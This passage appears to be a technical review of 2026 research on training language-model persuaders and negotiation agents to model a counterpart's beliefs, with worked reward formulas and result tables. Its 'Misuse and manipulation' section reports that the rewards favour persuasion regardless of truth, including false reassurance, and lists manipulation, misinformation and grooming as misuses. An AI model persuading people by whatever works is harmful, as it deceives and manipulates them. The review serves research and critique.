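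To train the predictor, Han and colleagues repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-7B, which played the persuadee during training, how much it agreed with such claims, and collected about 25,000 answers. The trained predictor predicted the exact level of agreement 60% of the time, compared with 40% for a prompted GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing. Part of that lead comes from the predictor's training on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, which GPT-4o had never seen.

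The persuader itself learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The reward depends on the persuadee's agreement, S, which runs from 0 to 1. Because language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, the researchers ask about each on a scale from 0 to 4 and combine the answers:

S = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8

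If S rises, the reward is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. Suppose the persuadee's answers are 1 for the claim and 3 for its opposite, so S is 0.25. If both answers then move to 2, S becomes 0.5 and the reward is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. An equal rise from 0.75 to 1 would give the full reward of 1, because Han and colleagues assume the last doubts are the hardest to remove. If S falls, the penalty is the fall divided by the previous level.

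The table gives the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, over three collections of debate topics. Only Qwen2.5-7B served as a persuadee in training.

| Persuader | Persuadee Qwen2.5-7B | Persuadee Llama-3.1-8B | Persuadee Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
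| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 17.3 |

On average, the small persuader beat GPT-4o by 39% in relative terms. Its lead over Gemma-3 and DeepSeek-R1 is marginal, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and depends on which model is being persuaded. Against Phi-4, it did hardly better than its untrained version and much worse than either of the larger models. A version built on Llama-3.2-3B reached a higher average of 24.4 points, but most of its gain came from reinforcement learning, which alone raised its average from 12.4 to 21.8, while the partner model added only 2.6 points.

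Han and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as the persuadee throughout. Training the persuader with the list of objections but no predicted attitudes produced a rise of only 11.9 points, compared with 14.7 points from reinforcement learning with neither. A list of possible objections may distract a persuader that can't tell which ones the persuadee holds. Adding the objections and attitudes to the prompt of an untrained Qwen2.5-3B didn't help, and GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points from them.

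Replacing the predictions with the persuadee's true answers raised the result only from 19.2 points to 19.4. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the predictor is reliable. But the predictor was wrong about the exact level four times in ten, so the small gain may instead mean that the persuader needs only a rough idea of which objections the persuadee holds firmly.

The advantage grew in longer conversations. After ten turns each, the ToMAP persuader was 10.6 points ahead of the one trained only with reinforcement learning, which had begun to repeat itself. The ToMAP persuader also conceded points and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model.

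### Desire, then belief, then strategy

*Think Thrice Before You Speak*, published in May 2026, leaves the language model unchanged and gives it a store of labelled cases to consult. Its dataset, ToM-BPD, contains 504 dialogues with 3,926 messages from PersuasiveToM. A language model proposed the labels, and volunteers who had passed a qualifying test corrected them. Eight of the 23 who took the test failed. The first 100 dialogues form the test set, and the other 404 supply the store's 1,564 cases.

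One dialogue from the test set shows how the steps work. John has a job interview with a project to improve digital infrastructure in rural areas. His friend Mary urges him to study online privacy first. John replies that he appreciates the suggestion but isn't sure how relevant privacy is, because he is focusing on infrastructure.

The system summarises the exchange in a sentence or two, leaving out most of the specific wording, and retrieves the five past cases with the most similar summaries. Four of the five have the desire label −1 (unwilling). For each of the three labels, the system averages the label's share of the five cases with the language model's own probability for it. Suppose the fifth case is labelled 0 (hesitant), and the model gives 0.3 to unwilling and 0.6 to hesitant. Unwilling then scores (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 and hesitant (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, so including the past cases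 changes the top label from hesitant to unwilling.

To infer John's beliefs, the system retrieves similar cases that share the inferred desire and adds them to the prompt as examples. With these cases, Qwen3-8B writes that John finds digital infrastructure interesting and is uncertain whether studying privacy would benefit the project. Without them, GPT-5 writes that John considers studying privacy unnecessary. The difference matters to Mary because a concrete example of a privacy problem in a rural network might resolve John's uncertainty, but would be less likely to reverse a firm view.

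The published example ends with the belief. In the remaining step, the system retrieves ten cases similar to both the summary and the belief, and chooses one of nine strategies, such as supplying information, telling a personal story or asking about the persuadee's concerns. The cases count for 70% of this decision and the model for 30%.

| Model | Desire | Belief | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
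| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieved cases | 72.8% | 54.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 17.8% | 20.7% |

The retrieved cases clearly help Qwen3-8B. Its lead over GPT-5 on beliefs is 32.8 points in these results, though the paper's abstract gives the 22.8 mentioned earlier. The comparison with larger models is less convincing because they had no cases to learn the labelling rules from. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the unaided Qwen3-8B all labelled John hesitant, which seems a fair reading of "I'm not sure", but the annotation rules count such a remark as negative, so the correct label is "unwilling".

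The strategy scores have a similar weakness. A prediction counts as correct if it matches what the persuader in the dialogue did next, whether or not that was a good idea. The most common strategy, expressing a view, makes up 30% of the dataset, so always predicting it would probably score higher than GPT-5.

The study also had six volunteers play the persuadee in conversations with the systems, on topics the volunteers had chosen. Five graduate students with a background in linguistics compared the systems' replies. They judged Qwen3-8B with retrieved cases better than GPT-5 at identifying the persuadee's state in 55% of comparisons and worse in 26%. They judged it more persuasive in 43% and less persuasive in 26%. The gap in persuasiveness was smaller when GPT-5 reasoned step by step, with Qwen3-8B judged better in 43% of comparisons and worse in 36%. The study measured the students' opinions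 of the replies, not whether the volunteers changed their minds.

All three steps work with a real persuadee, because they need only the conversation and the stored cases. They took about eight seconds per turn on one high-end graphics processor, which is tolerable in a text chat but awkward in speech. The method also needs the language model's output probabilities, so the researchers could not apply it in full to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

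### Rewarding changes inside a simulated persuadee

A persuader that learns only from the end of a conversation can't tell which message determined the outcome. In PROBE-RPO, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues therefore measure the persuadee's state after every exchange. They first built a simulator, PersuArena, in which Qwen3-14B plays persuadees with hidden profiles. Each profile specifies the persuadee's motives, trust in the persuader and one of four kinds of resistance. The last column gives the share of test conversations in which the trained persuader won full acceptance.

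| Resistance | Why the persuadee pushes back | What should help | Full acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | Is convinced of the opposite | Evidence | 60.0% |
| Identity threat | Sees the position as part of who they are | A way to change without losing face | 63.9% |
| Autonomy resistance | Dislikes pressure, however good the argument | A real choice | 40.9% |
| Ambivalent avoidance | Wants conflicting things | Help in naming and resolving the conflict | 23.5% |

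In one of the 120 test scenarios, a hospital's chief medical officer wants the head of critical care to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. Her strongest argument is that the hospital could lose its accreditation as a trauma centre. But his hidden profile makes him more resistant if he senses any hint of an administrative motive, so she has to discover from his replies that the argument will backfire.

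After each reply, the researchers copy the conversation and add a yes/no question to the copy. They read the probabilities that Qwen3-14B gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, then throw the copy away, so the question never affects the conversation. Three such probes ask whether the persuader has understood the persuadee's worries, whether the persuader is being persuasive, and whether the persuadee is more open than before. Each probe's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it runs from −1 to 1. The average of the three is the belief state, B, and the reward for a turn is half its change:

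reward = (B after the turn − B before the turn) / 2

Liu and colleagues report the scores for a conversation in which a laboratory manager asks a senior scientist to preregister and replicate a result before publishing it. The scientist's profile is autonomy resistance. In turn 3, the manager proposes a 30-day plan with no forms or committees, and in turn 4 the manager tells the scientist to set the terms.

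| After turn | Understood | Persuasive | More open | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The reward for turn 3 is (0.45 + 0.98)/2, or about 0.72, and the reward for turn 4 is (0.94 − 0.45)/2, or about 0.24. The scientist accepts in the next turn. A reward based only on the outcome would have credited all five turns equally, including the first two, which changed almost nothing.

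The turn rewards add up to half the total change in B, so the persuader can't earn more by prolonging the conversation. Liu and colleagues weight these rewards by 0.5 and add a larger reward for the outcome: 3 for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A separate language model also scores the persuader's strategy at the end.

| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Rejection |
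|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, outcome and strategy rewards only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, turn rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |

PROBE-RPO achieved full acceptance in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best training method without turn rewards and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best off-the-shelf model tested. With 120 scenarios, the 17-point gap between the two training methods could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 29 points. The off-the-shelf comparison did not include the strongest models of the time. Most of the improvement came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, and rejections were slightly more common than with outcome rewards alone.

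A persuadee who feels understood does not always agree. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the turn rewards, the persuader raised the belief state just as far but won full acceptance in only 30% of scenarios. Asking about the persuadee's concerns earned the highest turn rewards but had no significant effect on acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, increased acceptance most, even though it earned the lowest turn rewards. Similarly, the persuader trained on turn rewards alone won conditional acceptance about twice as often as full acceptance.

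The probes are used only in training. A real persuadee has no output probabilities to read, and even in the tests the persuader saw only the conversation. A deployed persuader would have to infer what the probes measured from that alone. It also produces no separate estimate of the persuadee, so people cannot inspect or correct its partner model, whereas they could with ToMAP or the retrieved cases.

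The trained model asked about the persuadee's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages, and later turned to practical details and requests for commitment. Liu and colleagues say it learned this pattern through training, without explicit instruction. However, every persuader's prompt in the study included the advice to "diagnose first", and the untrained model also asked most of its questions early. Training seems to have taught the model mainly to follow its questions with concrete plans.

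### Checks against people

Language models played the persuadees in training for ToMAP and PROBE-RPO, and wrote the dialogues that *Think Thrice Before You Speak* uses as cases. A persuader may therefore learn what persuades language models. Han and colleagues had human experts judge the persuadee's final attitude in 100 ToMAP conversations, and the experts agreed with the model's own answer 78% of the time. This shows that the simulated persuadee's words fit its stated attitude, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded a person. Liu and colleagues did no human evaluation.

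The most direct comparison of simulated and human belief change gives reason to doubt that language models can track a persuadee's views. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person from the same comments, the person's starting view and a personal profile. On a five-point scale, the average error in the final view ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

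The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and most gave too many neutral answers. They also could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. For all six models, the correlation between their rankings of the comments and people's was close to zero. This may be the most serious failure for training a persuader, because the persuader needs to learn which argument suits which person.

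Age, personality and similar details did not consistently make the simulations more accurate. A person's starting view was essential. When the models had to infer it from the profile, all six predicted final views that were systematically wrong. A persuader could learn more by asking people for their current views than by guessing from their personal details.

A simulated persuadee may also be swayed by things that aren't arguments. Moore and colleagues tested a "naive" persuader that only repeats that the proposition is true or false. An ordinary prompted model playing the persuadee changed its belief more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition raised its belief that governments should be able to censor the internet from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 left it at 3%. The naive persuader ranked second of six when tested on the prompted model, but last when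 tested on the belief-network simulator described earlier. ToMAP guards against this fault by penalizing repeated wording in training, and PersuArena does so by instructing its persuadees to resist repetition.

Simulated people tend to be too helpful as well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in customer-service conversations. The simulators were more cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. PersuArena may add to the problem by telling the persuadee to state each concern "explicitly and in plain language". Asking about concerns works well on such a persuadee, but a person may be too embarrassed to state their real concern or may not know what it is.

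Some evidence supports simulating persuadees. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuader, then repeated the conversations with simulated versions of those people built from their self-descriptions. A language model rated the persuader's effect at 4.9 out of 9 with the people and 4.8 with the simulations. But the correlation between paired conversations was only 0.45, so the simulations matched the average much better than individual conversations. In the same benchmark, showing ten persuader models the simulated persuadee's true profile raised their effect by 18% on average, while inaccurate profiles made little difference.

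Training a persuader on varied simulated persuadees may make it less dependent on how one model behaves. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained on a mixture of simulated decision-makers produced more belief change in new cases than persuaders trained on only one kind. PROBE-RPO's results also depended on which model played the persuadee. In a smaller set of scenarios, its persuader won full acceptance in 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna but in 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Identity threat was among the easiest kinds of resistance to overcome with Qwen3-14B and the hardest with Claude Haiku 4.5, so the resistance figures above reflect how Qwen3-14B played the profiles as much as the psychology behind them.

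Conversations with people would provide better training data, but inferring a persuadee's state from them is still hard. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) used 1,035 dialogues between people and AI systems to test whether language models could predict how far each person's belief had shifted. The predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the true shifts, so they accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation. The models were also systematically miscalibrated.

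### Misuse and manipulation

The rewards in ToMAP and PROBE-RPO measure whether the persuadee is persuaded, not whether the claim is true or the decision is good for the persuadee. ToMAP's prompt forbids unverified information, but its reward doesn't check for it. In the laboratory example, the persuader let the scientist set the terms because this works on somebody who dislikes pressure, but the same training would favour false reassurance if that worked better.

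The researchers acknowledge the danger in general terms. In the ToMAP paper, Han and colleagues warn that such models could manipulate opinions or spread misinformation. They want people to know when an AI system is trying to persuade them and to be able to opt out, and they discourage experiments that hide the persuader's identity. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* mentions deceptive marketing and recommends disclosure and strict safeguards in areas such as finance and politics.

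Liu and colleagues add the online grooming of children to the possible misuses, and leave the integration of ethical limits to future work. They suggest a probe that asks whether the persuadee feels pressured, with a penalty when the answer moves towards "yes", which would fit their method well. It would share the weakness of the other probes, since a simulated persuadee might not feel pressured by what would pressure a person.

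Better simulators would make such safeguards more accurate, but they would also help manipulators practise. Moore and colleagues make this point about their own simulator, and recommend human oversight and tests for deception whenever anyone uses it to improve a persuader. Screening messages for manipulative tactics is unlikely to be enough. *The Hidden Puppet Master* found that existing methods could identify such tactics, but that their results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. It recommends auditing the change in belief itself.

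## From an estimate to a good move

A negotiator who has estimated the counterpart's priorities still has to choose an offer. Tests published in May 2026 show that language models often do this badly, even when their estimates are accurate.

### Scoring the possible deals

The campsite game has only 64 possible deals, so an agent can score every one. Cui and Lin use this rule:

score = own points + λ × the counterpart's expected points

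The expected points are an average over the six priority orders, weighted by the posterior. The weight λ sets how much a point for the counterpart counts relative to a point for the agent, and it is 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose A ranks food first, water second and firewood third, and believes there is a 0.7 probability that B has the reverse order and a 0.3 probability that B has the same order. The expected value to B of a package of food is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 points, compared with 4 for water and 4.4 for firewood.

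| Deal | A gets | A's points | B's expected points | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-even split | 2 food, 1 water, 1 firewood | 17 | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| Swap | 3 food, 1 water | 19 | 21.2 | 40.2 |
| Swap plus a water | 3 food, 2 water | 23 | 17.2 | 40.2 |

The rule correctly ranks the near-even split last, but it gives the other two deals the same score because moving a package of water from B to A gives A 4 more points and B 4 fewer. With λ at 1, the rule maximises the expected total regardless of how the parties share it.

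Other values of λ break the tie but can produce absurd offers. Points add up package by package, so the rule has A keep a package whenever its value to A is more than λ times its expected value to B. Every package is worth between 3 and 5 points, so the posterior can affect the offer only when λ is between 0.6 and about 1.67. A keeps all nine packages if λ is 0.5 and gives them all away if λ is 2. Cui and Lin ran into this problem when they set λ according to how much each player cared about other people's results. The agent kept nothing and scored 0 with λ at 2 for the more generous players, and kept everything and scored 36 with λ at 0.2 for the more selfish ones. The people in those dialogues averaged about 18. ASTRA's optimiser, described earlier, limits the problem by capping the agent's own points.

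A more selfish negotiator would maximise its own gain, subject to the counterpart accepting. To do this, it needs the probability that the counterpart will accept each deal. Suppose A is making a final offer, B will accept anything worth at least 18 points to B, and A gets 5 points if B refuses.

| Deal | B's points if B has the reverse order | B's points if B shares A's order | Chance that B accepts | A's expected points |
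|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-even split | 21 | 19 | 100% | 17.0 |
| Swap | 23 | 17 | 70% | 14.8 |
| Swap plus a water | 19 | 13 | 70% | 17.6 |

A should now ask for the extra water. The near-even split, which came last under the other rule, is a close second because B would accept it under either order. The split would be the best offer if the probability of the reverse order were below two thirds, so an overconfident A would lose points, as in the earlier example of a risky final offer. This approach also needs an estimate of the worst deal B would accept, which a priority order doesn't supply.

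A good posterior may do little to improve the choice of offer in a simple game. Cui and Lin replaced their planner's posterior with a uniform belief and compared its decisions with those of human players. The planner predicted acceptances with an F1 score of 0.926 using the uniform belief and 0.897 using the real posterior, and its offers were about as similar to the human ones in both cases. The earlier calculation of a question's value showed that a player in this game has a good plan even before learning anything about the counterpart. The test also measures how well the planner imitates people, who don't always make the best offer.

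### Does the stated belief affect the move?

Cui and Lin trained a small model, the student, to imitate their Bayesian agent. The student writes out its posterior before its move. To test whether the move follows from the posterior, they overwrote the posterior on all 1,054 test turns and let the student write the rest.

Replacing the posterior with certainty in the true order changed the student's move on 1.5% of turns, and replacing it with certainty in a badly wrong order changed the move on 1.8%. When the true order changed the move, the new move matched the human player's decision more closely in 5 cases and less closely in 11.

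The student is slightly less rigid than these percentages suggest, because most turns are ordinary conversation and the test counted only changes in the type of move or the terms of a deal. Cui and Lin identified 181 turns with a decision or an offer to assess. Even if all of the roughly 19 changes caused by the wrong order fell on those turns, the student would have changed its move on only about one in ten of them.

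On the same 181 turns, they compared the student's move with the one that the scoring rule recommended, given the student's own posterior.

| Student's most probable order | Followed the recommendation | Departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong | 27 | 38 |

The student departed from the recommendation on 58% of turns, whether it had the counterpart's priorities in the right order (67 of 116 turns) or the wrong one. In one dialogue, it correctly ranked the priorities as water, firewood, food, then rejected a deal that both the human player and the scoring rule accepted. Some departures may be harmless, since the rule often gives several deals the same score. But the seemingly random match between the student's moves and the posterior's recommendations, together with the results of the overwriting test, would be surprising if the posterior were guiding the student.

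Cui and Lin conclude that the student learned to produce beliefs and moves separately, each from the dialogue. A version trained without the posterior predicted acceptances slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.921 against 0.908. Llama-3.3-70B had a similar problem. It made a readable offer on 679 turns, but only 31% of those offers were the best deal under the priority order it had output most often.

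An agent's written belief is therefore weak evidence of why it acted. The safest remedy is to compute the move from the posterior in a separate routine, as the original agent does. Another proposed remedy is to penalise moves that contradict the stated belief during training.

### Selling a car with inside information

The student might have used its beliefs if they had been more reliable. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* avoids this problem by giving agents the counterpart's preferences. In the Salesforce study, two copies of Qwen3-235B had to settle ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories.

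Each party received random private weights for the terms. A party scores 0 at its reservation value and 1 at its ideal deal. An informed party also received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

| Who had the list | Qwen buyer | Qwen seller | Qwen, no deal | DeepSeek buyer | DeepSeek seller | DeepSeek, no deal |
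|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.640 | 0.411 | 11% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.627 | 0.448 | 5% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.710 | 0.395 | 10% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.681 | 0.440 | 8% |

Informing only the Qwen seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. The buyer's gain with Qwen is over three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The Qwen seller's loss is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the information didn't help the seller than that it hurt.

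These averages must leave out failed negotiations, because that many zeros would have made the standard errors much larger than those reported. If a failure counts as 0, informing the Qwen seller leaves the buyer's average at about 0.56 and reduces the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. However, the extra failures may be due to chance. When the researchers reran the uninformed condition for another test, only 5% of negotiations failed, compared with 13% the first time.

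The information did make deals more efficient. When both Qwen agents had it, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. In the second test, agreements came closer to a deal that neither side could improve on without hurting the other, with the average distance to the nearest such deal falling from 0.084 to 0.053. It is unclear why the informed side didn't keep more of the gain.

Ignorance of the seller's preferences can't explain this. Before any offer, one informed buyer wrote in its reasoning that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's top three preferences. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' accuracy about the seller's five most important preferences was above 0.7. This shows they paid attention to the list of preferences, though repeating a list is much easier than inferring the preferences.

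### Concessions without anything in return

Two measures track how agents acted on their beliefs. The first, c, is the agent's concession towards its counterpart. For each term that the agent mentions in its reasoning as mattering to the counterpart, d is +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less. Δ is the change in the agent's offer since its previous one.

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

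The second measure is the agent's own gain, g. It averages the changes on the agent's K most important terms, counting a change as positive when it favours the agent:

g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ

Here θ is the agent's weight for the term, and only its sign matters.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, late delivery and a low trade-in allowance. It believes that the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price by 0.2 of the permitted range. The concession c is (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.2. With no other changes, the seller's own gain is −0.2/3, or −0.07. If, in return for the same price cut, the seller delays delivery by 0.3 of its range and reduces the trade-in allowance by 0.2, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1.

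When Qwen agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least for its concessions. DeepSeek-R1's sellers also got nothing in return for their concessions in any condition, although its buyers gained slightly when they conceded and only the seller had the list.

In these measures, a concession looks uncompensated even if the other side reciprocates on its next turn, and g gives terms equal weight even when some matter much more than others. But the final deals support the same conclusion. When the Qwen parties wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't make up the loss on price. Their prices differed by less than $1,000 on average from those in deals where the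 buyer gave way.

In 123 sedan deals pooled across the conditions, the final price was much more strongly related to the opening price than to either party's weight on price. This fits anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned, and suggests that the agents adjusted each other's figures instead of working out which terms to trade. The researchers did not set the opening price at random, so something else about the negotiation may have influenced both prices. An agent could still guard against anchoring by calculating its target before it reads the first offer.

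### A template for trades

If agents make concessions without getting anything in return, an obvious remedy is to make them ask for something in exchange. The researchers required both parties to complete a short plan before each offer, naming a term to concede, a term to demand and a package that linked them.

| Qwen agents | Buyer | Seller | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
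| Uninformed, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Uninformed, with plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Informed, with plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The plans did not make deals more efficient, and DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain either. In one exchange that may show why, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied with an offer of the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal makes sense alone, but the seller's plan did not address the trade the buyer had suggested and reopened the term the buyer wanted.

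Both parties used the template, so the test can't show whether an agent with a plan would do better than an opponent without one. The template also had the agent propose a sensible-sounding trade but didn't require it to calculate what the trade was worth. An agent that scored complete packages, as in the campsite example, could at least check whether its proposal was better than the current offer.

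### Why did the sellers give ground?

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* interprets these results to mean that the models can describe what the other side wants but can't use that description to plan over several turns. The template's failure fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

Another possibility is that language models accommodate the other party because developers train them to be helpful. A seller model may treat a list of what the buyer wants as a list of requests, which would explain why information made sellers give more away. But a general habit of pleasing people doesn't fully explain Qwen's behavior, because its buyers generally moved their offers against what they thought the seller wanted. The habit might be specific to sellers, perhaps because so much text about selling is about satisfying customers. DeepSeek-R1 accommodated the other party in both roles, which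 fits a general habit better.

The informed agents had instructions to exploit what they knew. Their prompt described the other side's critical items as leverage, told them never to give away valued items for free, and advised offering "JUST ENOUGH" for the other side to accept. However, the list didn't include the other side's reservation value, so an agent had no direct way to work out how much was enough.

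In the rest of the prompt, the researchers told both parties that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. They had set the reservation value at the worst feasible contract, so almost any deal met this standard. These instructions may have made both sides too ready to settle, but they applied equally to buyers and sellers, so they can't explain the imbalance alone. Removing them while keeping the list would be a useful test. Another would be to train the same model to bargain for its own score, since training might change a habit of accommodation more easily than a lack of planning ability.

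### A counterpart with a known hidden type

When one language model negotiates with another, a bad result may be due to either of them. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using a simulated counterpart with fixed rules. In its TERMS-Bench price game, described at the start, the counterpart's hidden type consists of a reservation value, an urgency and a stance.

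The rules determine the chances that the counterpart accepts an offer or walks away, and how it sets its next price. After its opening price, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its reservation value, with some random noise. A seller with a reservation value of 60 and a last price of 90 would ask for about 84 if it moved a fifth of the way. Urgency makes the counterpart move faster, and an aggressive stance makes it move more slowly. GPT-5.2 writes the counterpart's messages but does not affect its prices or decisions.

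Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the same 1,800 cases. In a third of the cases, no deal could suit both sides. In the others, they measured the share of the available surplus that the model won. For example, if the buyer would pay up to 80 and the seller would accept as little as 60, a seller that gets 75 wins 15 of the 20 available, or 0.75.

The models also stated their beliefs about the hidden type. The belief error averages three numbers, each from 0 to 1:

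belief error = (reservation error + urgency error + stance error) / 3

The reservation error is the distance between the estimated and true reservation values, divided by the width of the permitted price range. The urgency error is the distance between the estimated and true urgency. The stance error is a Brier score over the three possible stances, equal to half the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose prices range from 0 to 100. A model estimates a limit of 72 when the true limit is 60, and an urgency of 0.5 when the true urgency is 0.7. It assigns probabilities of 0.5 to conciliatory, 0.3 to neutral and 0.2 to aggressive when the counterpart is neutral. The three errors are 0.12, 0.20 and ½(0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04) = 0.39, so the belief error, their average, is about 0.24.

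| Model | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.640 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.618 | 0.228 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 0.237 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 0.212 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.597 | 0.236 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 0.242 |
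| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 0.251 |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth in results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate beliefs and ranked fifth. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the differences in results come mostly from the prices they agreed. A simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit each time won 0.387 of the surplus, about twice GPT-4o-mini's share.

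The models learned little about stance, which the average error doesn't show. A uniform guess has a stance error of 0.333. Of the ten models with published breakdowns, only Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 beat it, with errors between 0.324 and 0.326. The stronger models were much better at estimating the reservation value, with errors between 0.106 and 0.126.

### Dividing the shortfall

To find out why a model falls short, Zhang and colleagues compare its results under different information. They also calculate a reference strategy by working backwards from the final round, using the simulator's rules. If U is the average gain, the shortfall divides into three parts:

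U(reference) − U(base) = [U(posterior) − U(base)] + [U(type) − U(posterior)] + [U(reference) − U(type)]

In the base condition, the model infers everything on its own. In the posterior condition, it is given a summary of the correct posterior each round, and in the type condition, it is given the counterpart's true type. The three brackets measure inference, remaining uncertainty and control, meaning the ability to choose good moves once the type is known.

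Suppose a model gains 11 on its own, 11.5 when given the posterior and 14 when given the true type, while the reference gains 15. Of the shortfall of 4, 0.5 (about 13%) is due to inference, 2.5 (about 63%) to uncertainty and 1 (25%) to control.

The published results cover four models. The paper's text doesn't state every share, but they must add up to 100%.

| Model | Inference | Remaining uncertainty | Control |
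|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the correct posterior and only a little better when given the partner's true type, so better inference would not have helped it. Claude Opus 4.7 made up only 1% of its shortfall against the reference when given the correct posterior, but it did better than the reference when given the true type.

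A negative share for control means that a model did better than the reference strategy, which couldn't happen if the reference were optimal. The likely explanation is that, in the detailed protocol, the reference acts from the posterior without access to the true type, so a model with that access has an advantage. The reference also uses a simplified set of types and prices, so it isn't perfectly optimal. However, a table note elsewhere in the paper describes a reference with full information, which makes the control figures harder to interpret.

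If the reference does act from the posterior, it is fairer to compare it with the model that has been given the same posterior. In that comparison, correcting the model's beliefs still leaves 99% of the shortfall for Claude Opus 4.7, and 82% each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Most of the shortfall would then come from choosing poorly when several types are still possible. However, the reference also has the advantage of knowing the rules by which the counterpart accepts and concedes.

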